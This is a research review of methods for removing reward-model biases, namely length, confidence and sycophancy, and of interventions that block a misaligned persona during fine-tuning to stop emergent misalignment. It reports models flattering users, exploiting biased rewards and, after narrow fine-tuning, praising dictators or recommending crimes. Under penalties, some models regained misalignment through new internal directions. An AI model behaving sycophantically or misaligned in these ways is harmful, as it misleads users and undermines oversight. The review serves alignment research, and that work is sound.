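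Such preferences can be slight. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that always choosing the longer reply matches about 57% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They also cite earlier work in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of people's preferences.

Reinforcement learning on these rewards amplifies the preferences. The usual objective favors high rewards but penalizes departures from the starting model π₀, with a weight β on the penalty. Its exact solution is

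$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equal. The reward model then gives agreement a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the chat model starts out agreeing half the time and the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model ends up agreeing 98% of the time. Researchers often use best-of-N sampling instead, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, because it has a similar effect without any training.

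The size and even the direction of a bias vary between reward models. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model on data in which the preferred replies were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Its rewards still rose with length on a separate benchmark (correlation 0.533). In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that an older reward model favored wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalized them.

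### Subtracting a probe's output from the reward

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on a reward model's representations to give each reply a sycophancy score s. They then subtracted a multiple of it from the reward:

$$\hat r = r-\lambda s$$

Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward. They trained the probe on about 400 examples. When these were all opinion questions, the probe learned to flag all agreement, so they added factual questions on which agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

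In a test of the corrected reward, a chat model commented on 300 poems after the user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the comments were more positive when the user gave an opinion than when they gave none. The positivity gap is the difference between how often this happened when the user liked the poem and how often it happened when they disliked it, so it is near zero if the user's opinion has no effect. With UltraRM's original reward, best-of-N sampling widened the gap as N rose to 32, while the corrected reward narrowed it. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, even the original reward narrowed the gap, and the corrected one narrowed it further.

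Although the poems were new, the probe's training data included the same cue, in comments on other poems that the user liked or disliked. In those examples, the sycophantic comments were positive or negative and the others were neutral. The probe may therefore partly penalize strong opinions, and blander comments would narrow the gap without being more honest.

Fein and colleagues instead project a direction p out of the reward model's last representation h. They find p by averaging, for example, the representations of long and short answers and subtracting. When the final layer is linear, with weights u, the new reward is

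$$\tilde r = r-(u\cdot p)\,(p\cdot h)$$

This edit also subtracts a probe's output from the reward, but it weights that output by u·p, the reward model's reliance on the direction, so nobody has to choose λ. No nonlinear layers follow the edit, so it avoids one of the main weaknesses of linear erasure inside a language model. The guarantee still holds only for data similar to the data used to compute p.

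To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues wrote three answers to each of many school math problems: a short correct one, a wrong one of similar length, and a correct one almost three times as long. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. The edit narrowed the gap between these two rates in every model where the gap was large.

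Removing the length direction also reduced length bias beyond math. On RewardBench2, a broad set of reply comparisons, it lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067 for the older model. Average accuracy over five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 sampling on new math problems, the edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general instructions, it improved the selected replies for four of the five reward models, but for this test Fein and colleagues had fitted the direction to other instructions from the same collection.

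Removing confidence cues had mixed results. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for stating low, medium or high confidence, then measured how well the confidence statement a reward model preferred correlated with whether it could identify the correct answer. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing only half of the component along these directions left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

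The sycophancy test used questions that each reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. The table shows how often, before any edit, each model preferred the user's answer when the user did suggest one.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer (ideal: 0%) | User suggests the correct answer (ideal: 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
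| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Removing an agreement direction could not lower the first column without also lowering the second or causing other problems. If sycophancy were just a bonus added to the reward, subtracting it would restore the answers the model prefers without a suggestion, which are all correct here. The failure suggests that the direction also carries evidence about correctness. A bonus for agreement also cannot explain why the unedited DeBERTa rejected the correct answer about 40% of the time when the user suggested it.

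### Changing the reward model's representations

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) zeroed out SAE features that respond to Markdown formatting and rebuilt the reward model's representation from the rest. To choose the features, they generated 500 pairs of replies with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Average accuracy over six reward models rose by 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply has the more attractive style.

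The features were chosen on different data from the benchmark, so this result shows generalization, but Markdown is an easy cue to remove. Most of the candidate features were in the first few layers, where networks tend to represent surface details. The SAEs came from the base language model and could not accurately reconstruct the reward models' representations beyond layer 9. Agreement depends on the meaning of both the user's message and the reply, so its features may lie deeper than layer 9.

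CausalRM, the method of Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tries to separate spurious features without naming them. It works as follows:

1. An encoder splits the representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part determines the reward.
2. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold.
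3. An adversary tries to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal part, and the encoder learns to prevent this.
4. A decoder rebuilds the original representation from both parts, so that the encoder can't simply discard information.

The adversary keeps useful information out of the non-causal part, but spurious information can still enter the causal part. If agreement predicts the raters' choices throughout the training data, keeping it in the causal part lowers the loss. Calling one part causal therefore doesn't solve the identification problem.

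CausalRM still outperformed a standard reward model on unseen data and after reinforcement learning. It picked the better answer 85.6% of the time on unseen math datasets, compared with 83.0% for the standard model, and 62.3% of the time on unseen dialogue datasets, compared with 59.7%. When each reward model was used to train a language model with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the one trained with CausalRM answered 89.6% of the math problems correctly, and the other answered 83.1%.

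Li and colleagues do name the cue. Their method, DIR, aims to maximize

$$I(\text{predicted choice};\,\text{replies})-\lambda\,I(\text{predicted choice};\,b)$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of dependence that also covers nonlinear relations, and b is the bias, such as which reply is longer. In practice, a small network learns to predict b from the difference between the two replies' representations, while the reward model learns to make that prediction harder. This is close to the adversarial training that Elazar and Goldberg found incomplete, and here too some of the bias remained. The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, although part of it may be legitimate, since longer replies are sometimes better.

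After PPO training, DIR did better than expected from its modest effect on the correlation. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 66.2 on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8 for the baseline, and replies on a separate chat benchmark shortened from 754 to 679 tokens. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token instead lowered the average to 61.4. With a second starting model, that penalty scored 56.5, slightly above the baseline's 55.7, and DIR scored 59.3.

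Both methods also reduced "sycophancy", but only in the form of a planted phrase. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones. On test data where the phrase was uninformative, this lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. Li and colleagues planted "Yes, you are right." in 40% of the training pairs, usually in the preferred reply. When the phrase appeared in the worse reply at test time, DIR was 88.6% accurate and a standard reward model 82.6%. Neither phrase depends on what the user believes, whereas real agreement has no fixed wording and is sometimes correct.

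| Method | Evidence on new data | Evidence on sycophancy | Strongest test of the edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe penalty (Papadatos and Freedman) | Comments on new poems | Smaller positivity gap | Best of 32 |
| Projection (Fein and colleagues) | Length and hedging | Failed on real agreement | Best of 64, for length |
| SteerRM | Markdown | None | Fixed pairs of replies |
| CausalRM | Overall accuracy | Planted phrase only | PPO |
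| DIR | Length | Planted phrase only | PPO |

None of these studies trains a chat model with reinforcement learning on a reward from which the researchers have removed real sycophancy.

### How one bias can replace another

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs of replies is a poor guide to what happens in training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, two rival reward models, InfoRM and GoalRM, were almost equally accurate on unseen math datasets, at 82.5% and 82.2%. But after PPO, the language model trained with GoalRM answered 88.5% of the problems correctly, while the one trained with InfoRM answered 49.9%, down from 80.0% before PPO.

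Lamparth and colleagues study how this gap can hide bias substitution. For example, a reward model might favor both long replies and confident ones. If the developer removes the reward for length, training may push the chat model toward confident replies instead.

They describe the usual fix as an operation on the reward. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be measurable features of a reply, such as length and confidence. On a fixed test set, the developer fits

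$$r=g_1\phi_1+g_2\phi_2+\dots+\text{remainder}$$

and subtracts g₁φ₁ to remove length. By construction, the corrected reward's coefficient for length is now exactly zero on the test set. But the trained chat model produces different replies, and length may be related to the remainder differently among those.

They classify outcomes by how true quality and the other spurious features change after training with the corrected reward instead of the original one.

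| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Another class covers fixes whose outcome depends on which test set the developer used to fit them. Under these definitions, a change in either direction counts, so even a length fix that also made the model less sycophantic would be a contaminated success.

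### What a fixed test set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish successful removal, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every reply in the set.

Their proof uses features with Gaussian distributions, and a small example shows the idea. Suppose the starting model's replies have features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights c. Training then moves the average features to Σc/β. Removing the weight on length, c₁, therefore changes the average of feature j by

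$$\Delta_j=-\,\frac{\Sigma_{j1}\,c_1}{\beta}$$

where Σⱼ₁ is the covariance between feature j and length in the starting model's own replies. Take c₁ = β = 1, and let true quality be accuracy. Four starting models can then give four different outcomes with the same reward model and the same fix:

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with accuracy | Effect of removing the reward for length |
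|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | Accuracy rises by 0.3: successful removal |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | Accuracy and confidence both rise: contaminated success |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | Confidence rises and accuracy falls: harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | Accuracy falls: overcorrection |

A test set of replies from other models is identical in all four cases, so every score computed on it is identical too.

The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because the outcome depends on the chat model and the test set contains no information about that model. If the test set consisted of the starting model's own replies, it would reveal the covariances in this example. But developers usually judge reward models on shared benchmarks of other models' replies, so the warning applies to common practice.

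Rankings also don't measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves the order of the replies unchanged, so a benchmark that only checks the order gives the same score. In training, though, halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, which keeps the chat model closer to where it started. Removing a feature can do this by accident, because it usually changes the scale of the rewards.

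A companion theorem states that measuring quality and the other spurious features in the trained models' replies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes.

### A length penalty that made answers worse

Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO, another common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens in a reply and ran each setting with four random seeds. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions without answer options. The last row shows how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it.

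| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The strong length penalty shortened replies, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its confidence also predicted correctness less well. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models already score confident answers higher. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models were on average 22.6% less accurate at scoring a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.

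The loss of accuracy is well supported, but its size is uncertain because the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The evidence for substitution is weaker. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from additional wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't measure whether the trained model's rewards depended more on confidence than before.

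The penalty was also stronger than needed to correct the bias. Training without it lengthened replies by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 was enough to undo that, with a small loss of accuracy that could be due to chance. At λ = 8, replies were well below their original length, which looks at least partly like overcorrection. A developer who checked only reply length and MMLU would still have concluded that the penalty worked.

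Sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. The starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers under pressure, so there was less room for an increase than if that rate had been lower.

A second experiment tested two published length fixes with best-of-64 sampling. One, post-hoc calibration, fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On general instructions, this lowered the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 sampling only compares replies to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On math problems, the accuracy of one reward model's selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

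Fein and colleagues' projection reduced the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models on general instructions. But the replies one edited model selected won only 46.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with the unedited model's selections, where 50% means no change. The two papers share several authors, who ran the rival method without tuning it for each reward model, so the comparison may favor the projection.

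### A better test, and what it would miss

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published fixes for biases in preference training and found that none had enough reported evidence to certify successful removal. For five, true quality fell in at least one reported setting. For another twelve, reported quality improved after optimization, but no stated set of other biases was tracked. Quality after optimization wasn't measured for the remaining thirteen.

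They propose that anyone who claims to have removed a bias should:

1. optimize a chat model against both the original and the corrected reward, by best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning;
2. measure true quality in the resulting replies, along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy;
3. report how much the fix changed the scale of the rewards;
4. repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

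This is a sensible minimum, and most research groups should be able to run a best-of-N version. It has three main limits. First, it can only rule out substitution among measured features, so a model might shift to flattery or heavy formatting unnoticed. Second, it compares averages, which might not change if a model became more sycophantic about politics and less so about medicine. Third, it requires a measure of true quality, which is available for trivia but not for advice about a marriage. Using another reward model instead could bring the same biases back into the test.

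The test would also be useful for fixes that don't change the reward. One example is consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a cue. Lamparth and colleagues describe its side effects as an earlier case of substitution that had not been given that name.

### Editing the chat model itself

A developer can avoid the reward model by editing the finished chat model, which also prevents further training from exploiting what the edit missed. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, traces sycophancy to a single weight matrix in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Any weight matrix W can be written as

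$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots$$

Each term responds to one pattern v in its input by adding a multiple of u to its output, with strength σ. Shrinking the dominant part of one matrix steadily reduced sycophancy on forced-choice questions. Enlarging it made models sycophantic on otherwise neutral inputs, so the matrix affects sycophancy rather than merely correlating with it.

The method needs no examples of sycophancy. It finds the layer to edit by comparing how far the dominant part of each matrix stands out from the rest, and the same comparison gives a limit on how strong the edit can safely be. On one small model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

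But the edited part of the network probably does more than control sycophancy. The edit targets the dominant part of the matrix because it is large, not because it relates specifically to agreement. Noël finds that strong edits also affect the models' capabilities.

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) found direct evidence of such overlap in Llama-2-13B. It traced sycophancy to certain attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. These heads responded strongly when the user wrote "I don't think that's right", but they also gathered information from the rest of the user's input, so switching them off would probably remove more than sycophancy.

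The study therefore retrains selected components instead of deleting them. Retraining the whole model also reduced sycophancy, but it weakened general abilities such as mathematics and coding. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) similarly uses a sycophancy probe to choose about 3% of the neurons in two Gemma-2 models for retraining.

### From forced choices to conversation

In a forced-choice test, the model picks between fixed answers, such as "agree" and "disagree". These tests are easy to score, but most users of chat models ask open-ended questions. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier attempt to steer Llama 2 chat models with a sycophancy direction computed from multiple-choice questions. Subtracting the direction reduced sycophancy, as expected, but so did adding it, and the method generalized poorly to open-ended questions.

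Lamparth and colleagues' analysis of Reddit posts suggests why results may not carry over. They used 14,375 open-ended replies from eight language models to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each model also gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the person was at fault. Another language model judged whether each open-ended reply endorsed what the person had done.

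The two measures of sycophancy agreed in only 72% of cases, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the judge, but a fix that works perfectly on verdicts could still leave many sycophantic replies. After adjusting for the model and the post, endorsing replies were about 125 characters shorter than others, while verdicts showed no reliable relation to length. This is only a correlation, but it means a length penalty could favor endorsement in open replies without affecting a forced-choice test.

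Even on factual questions, less agreement is not always better. Suppose users are right in a share q of cases. An edit lowers agreement with wrong users by a and agreement with right users by b. If the model answers correctly whenever it rejects a wrong suggestion, the edit improves accuracy only if

$$(1-q)\,a>q\,b$$

If users are right 90% of the time, agreement with wrong users must fall by more than nine times as many points as agreement with right users to reduce total errors. AllenAI's reward model preferred the user's wrong answer 58.3% of the time. If a chat model agreed with wrong users at the same rate, eliminating all of that agreement would not be worth losing 6.5 points of agreement with right users. A developer might still accept a larger loss if confirming a false belief does more harm than rejecting a true one, for example about a drug interaction.

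Many conversations have no answer key, so nobody can calculate a or b for them. The positivity gap counts any effect of the user's opinion on a comment's tone as sycophancy. But a user who says they dislike a poem may want to know what is wrong with it, and a reply that focuses on its flaws can be responsive and honest. An edit that made the model ignore the user's opinion would close the gap but give that user a worse answer.

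## Does blocking a misaligned persona during fine-tuning stop misalignment from spreading?

Blocking a misaligned persona during fine-tuning has stopped most or all of the spread of misalignment in several small open models, at least in short training runs. In the clearest case, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data. Steering another model away from its misaligned persona during training, a similar-sounding method, doubled its misalignment.

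### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. As Nadaf recounts, the models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated topics. This is emergent misalignment, broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. What the data imply about the writer's intentions therefore seems to matter, since the code alone can't explain the effect.

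Most later studies score answers the same way. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count.

The identification problem also arises here, because two lessons fit the training data equally well: "write insecure code" and "act like someone who wants to harm the user". Only the second changes what a model says about unrelated topics such as dictators. The narrow behavior corresponds to the main-task feature, and the harmful persona corresponds to the spurious concept. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) points out that keeping the narrow behavior, though it is undesirable in itself, makes the test harder, because an intervention has to block general misalignment while leaving a specific bad behavior intact.

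### Finding the bad character

A persona direction is a direction, or a small set of directions, whose activation correlates with a model acting as a bad character. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found such directions in GPT-4o by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. According to OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, several of the features that became more active after fine-tuning were related to misaligned personas, and steering with them could both cause and reduce misalignment.

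Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models from three families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. They then steered models without this training, using one feature at a time. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning did.

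Random features whose activity changed by a similar amount almost never had this effect, so the persona features seem to be a cause of misalignment. But only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues picked as promising caused misalignment, and how much a feature changed during fine-tuning didn't predict whether it would. Blocking a persona therefore requires testing candidate directions by steering.

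### Why the timing of the edit matters

An edit during training can change what the model learns, whereas an edit afterwards can only hide it. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad financial advice is

$$u+3p$$

where u is a change specific to finance and p is a movement along a persona direction that affects every topic. Both start at 0, and fine-tuning has to raise the total to 1. Gradient descent moves p three times as fast as u, because p has three times the effect. It ends at u = 0.1 and p = 0.3. On unrelated topics only the persona matters, so the tendency to give bad answers there is 3p, or 0.9.

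If the developer ablates the persona after training, the tendency drops to 0 on unrelated topics and to 0.1 on finance. But p is still 0.3 in the weights, so the misalignment returns as soon as the ablation stops.

If the ablation is instead active throughout training, changing p doesn't affect the answers. The gradient for p is therefore zero, so p stays at 0 and training has to reach the target through u alone. The developer can switch the ablation off after training, and the model will still behave well on unrelated topics.

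Steering during training works differently because it adds a constant that training can compensate for. If steering lowers the total by 1, training must raise u + 3p to 2 to reach the target. The table shows how the model behaves after the edit is removed.

| Edit during training | Bad advice on finance afterwards | Bad answers on other topics afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Persona ablated | 1.0 | 0 |
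| Steering away from the persona, by 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Steering toward the persona, by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Real models are much more complicated, but this example predicts the direction of several experimental results. It also shows that ablation can succeed only if a finance-specific route to the target exists and training has no second persona direction to use instead.

### Projecting the persona out throughout training

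Nadaf extracted a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning:

1. Have the model write a neutral answer to a question.
2. Run the same answer through the model twice, once with a system prompt that calls its writer dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that calls the writer careful.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other. The answer's words are identical, so the difference reflects the description of the writer.
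4. Repeat this for many questions, and keep up to four main directions at each of three layers.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Every training step ablated all the persona directions from the activations. The gradient passes through the same ablation, so the training signal can't reach earlier layers through these directions either.

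The table shows the main results. The last two rows come from a variant that trains only the two kinds of weight matrix that write directly into the representation.

| Training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Bad financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
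| Two kinds of matrix only | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| The same, with the persona removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |

Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the zero comes from the trained weights, and a developer wouldn't have to run extra code in the finished model. The experiment also tests generalization, because the test questions were unrelated to the training data and Nadaf fixed the subspace before training began.

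The effect also held in other tests. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.02% with the projection and 25.3% without it. With training data of bad advice about extreme sports, the projection reduced the rate from 25.9% to zero. The subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's usual assistant character, but removing only the part that doesn't overlap worked equally well.

The narrow behavior, in the second column, fell by 90 points, although Nadaf had required it to stay within 5 points of its usual rate. A model that had learned nothing from the bad advice would get the same two zeros, and a developer could produce the same result by not training on the advice.

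The projection would be much more useful if it let a model learn the good parts of a mixed dataset. Nadaf fine-tuned a model on harmless data with the projection on, and it kept giving good advice. But the original model would also give good advice, so this doesn't show that the fine-tuned model learned anything.

One likely reason for the loss is the way Nadaf found the subspace. The prompts describe a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance, which almost describes the narrow task itself. In the example above, u and p would then be nearly the same. Nadaf accepts that the experiment can't distinguish between removing misalignment and removing the ability to portray any bad character.

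The random control is also weaker than it looks, because four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space usually account for less than 0.1% of a representation's squared length, while the persona directions account for much more. Removing a different subspace with a similar share of the squared length would be a fairer comparison, but Nadaf didn't test this.

### Editing the model after training

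When Nadaf projected the persona out of a model that was already misaligned, the misalignment rate fell by only about a third, from 27.9% to 17.7%. Projecting out a random subspace again made no difference. Either the fine-tuned model also expresses its misalignment in other ways, or the edit is less effective after fine-tuning than during it.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, got a somewhat larger reduction. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice. Ablating the persona direction while the fine-tuned model answered questions then reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating it at every layer reduced misalignment to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

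Steering can reduce a behavior more than ablation can, because it can push a representation past zero and offset other causes of the behavior, but it doesn't always do so. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering a misaligned Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty lowered its misalignment rate from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

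All of these edits have to stay on to work. Changing the weights would be more permanent, but Nadaf's attempts failed. In one, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the matrices that write into the representation, then injected the persona into the edited model at increasing strength. The edited model began to favor misaligned answers at the same injection strength as an unedited one. A new search for the persona found about 97% of it inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

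Projecting the weight gradient during training may have failed for a similar reason. A weight change that doesn't point along the persona direction can still alter the signals that later layers receive, and those layers can convert them into the persona. Projecting the persona out of the activations blocks this route at the chosen layers, however the weights change. Nadaf's results on weight edits are limited, though, because they rest on the probabilities the model assigned to prewritten answers, not on answers it generated, and because all the edits made after training used the same method of translating persona directions into weights.

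### Keeping the narrow behavior

Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked most of the misalignment while keeping the narrow behavior. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice, and kept 20 SAE features that passed two steering tests. Steering a feature one way had to make the original model misaligned, and steering it the other way had to realign the fine-tuned model.

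They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those features:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max\big(0,\,a_k-a_k^{0}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max\big(0,\,a_k^{0}-a_k\big)^2\Big]$$

Here aₖ is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and aₖ⁰ is its activation in the original model on the same text. K⁺ contains the features that misaligned training strengthens, and K⁻ those that it weakens. The penalty is zero unless a K⁺ feature activates more than it did in the original model or a K⁻ feature activates less, so the model can keep using these features as much as it did before.

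Across six kinds of bad training data, a strong penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93%. The narrow bad behavior became only about 4% less frequent, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The same 20 features worked for all six datasets, even though Ustaomeroglu and Qu had found them using financial advice alone. Penalizing random features didn't have this effect. The penalty applies only during training, so here too the finished model doesn't need to be edited.

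This is close to the ideal result, and it shows that a model can learn a narrow bad habit without becoming bad in general. The result probably differs from Nadaf's partly because the constraint is milder. Penalizing increases preserves the model's original ability to represent bad characters, while a projection deletes it. This explanation is only a guess, because the models and the measures of narrow behavior also differ.

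The weakness of the penalty appeared when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer. Misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. They ran several tests to find out how:

- They froze all the layers after the penalized one. Misalignment still returned, so it didn't depend on later layers learning a way around the penalty.
- They replaced the activations at the penalized layer with those of the original model while the new model wrote its answers. This eliminated the misalignment, so its cause was already present at that layer.
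- They searched for misalignment features again and found new ones. Penalizing both the old and the new features kept misalignment lower.

The model had apparently learned to produce the same behavior through other directions, a form of bias substitution inside the network. Suppose the earlier example also has a second persona direction, with a weight of 2. With the first one blocked, training would move u to 0.2 and the second persona to 0.4, so the tendency to give bad answers on other topics would be 0.8, hardly less than before.

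Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, had the same problem when they penalized movement along a single trait direction. Nadaf's own projection did keep working through a second pass over the data. But that model also hadn't learned to give the bad financial advice, so training may never have created another route to either behavior.

### When pushing the persona away backfires

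The most worrying result comes from Drake and Eberstadt, who fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of the persona direction from its activations. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training seeds, with an increase of at least 23 points in each. Misalignment was 16% to 19% when they steered along random directions of the same size, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

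They explain this as overcompensation. Bad medical advice is easier to produce with the persona active, so subtracting the persona increases the pressure on the model to learn the persona. The example with u and p behaves the same way.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, ablating the persona direction throughout training and removing the ablation before testing. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they ablated a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code about as often as the random control (8.0% against 10.4%), so the narrow behavior survived, unlike in Nadaf's experiment. But the misalignment result comes from a single training run, and the difference from the random control is about 13 misaligned answers against 35, out of 800 each.

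Drake and Eberstadt credit this method to concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues developed in 2025. It uses interpretability tools to find directions, ablates them during fine-tuning, and tests the model without the ablation. Drake and Eberstadt say it reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold on a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B.

To explain when removal helps, Drake and Eberstadt distinguish two ways in which a model can become misaligned:

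- **As a shortcut.** Insecure code doesn't look harmful, and LoRA has little capacity to learn a new skill from it. Activating an existing bad character is a cheap way to fit the data. Blocking it forces the model to learn the narrow skill instead.
- **Directly.** Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so learning to give it already takes the model close to general misalignment. The persona is then part of a solution that is spread across the network, and pushing against it leads training to compensate.

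Several results support the shortcut half of this account. Fine-tuning on insecure code made 3.4% of answers misaligned with LoRA, compared with 0.3% when all the weights were updated. Within LoRA, misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3% as the rank, which sets the capacity of the added matrices, rose from 1 to 64. Steering the original model toward the persona also lowered its prediction error on insecure code, but it lowered the error on secure code by about 70% as much, so most of that benefit isn't specific to insecure code.

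It is less certain when removal helps, because the experiment where intervening helped and the one where it did harm differ in almost every respect. The first used ablation, LoRA, insecure code and a 32B model, while the second used steering, full fine-tuning, medical advice and a 7B model. Nadaf also trained on openly harmful advice, in this case financial, yet projection during LoRA training eliminated the misalignment. This suggests that the choice between ablation and steering matters more than the kind of data.

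Nadaf also argues for this explanation, but the argument is partly based on a mistake. Nadaf cites the fall from 21.4% to 9.8% as a case where ablation during training worked on medical advice, but Drake and Eberstadt applied that ablation after training had finished. Neither paper ablates the persona while updating all the weights on openly harmful data, which would help to separate the two explanations.

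### Adding the bad direction instead

If subtracting a persona during fine-tuning makes the model compensate by learning more of it, adding the persona should make the model learn less of it. Chen and colleagues proposed a method for this called preventative steering, which uses persona vectors, directions in the model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or hallucination. The developer adds the vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model doesn't need to change its weights to express the trait, and stops adding it before the model is used.

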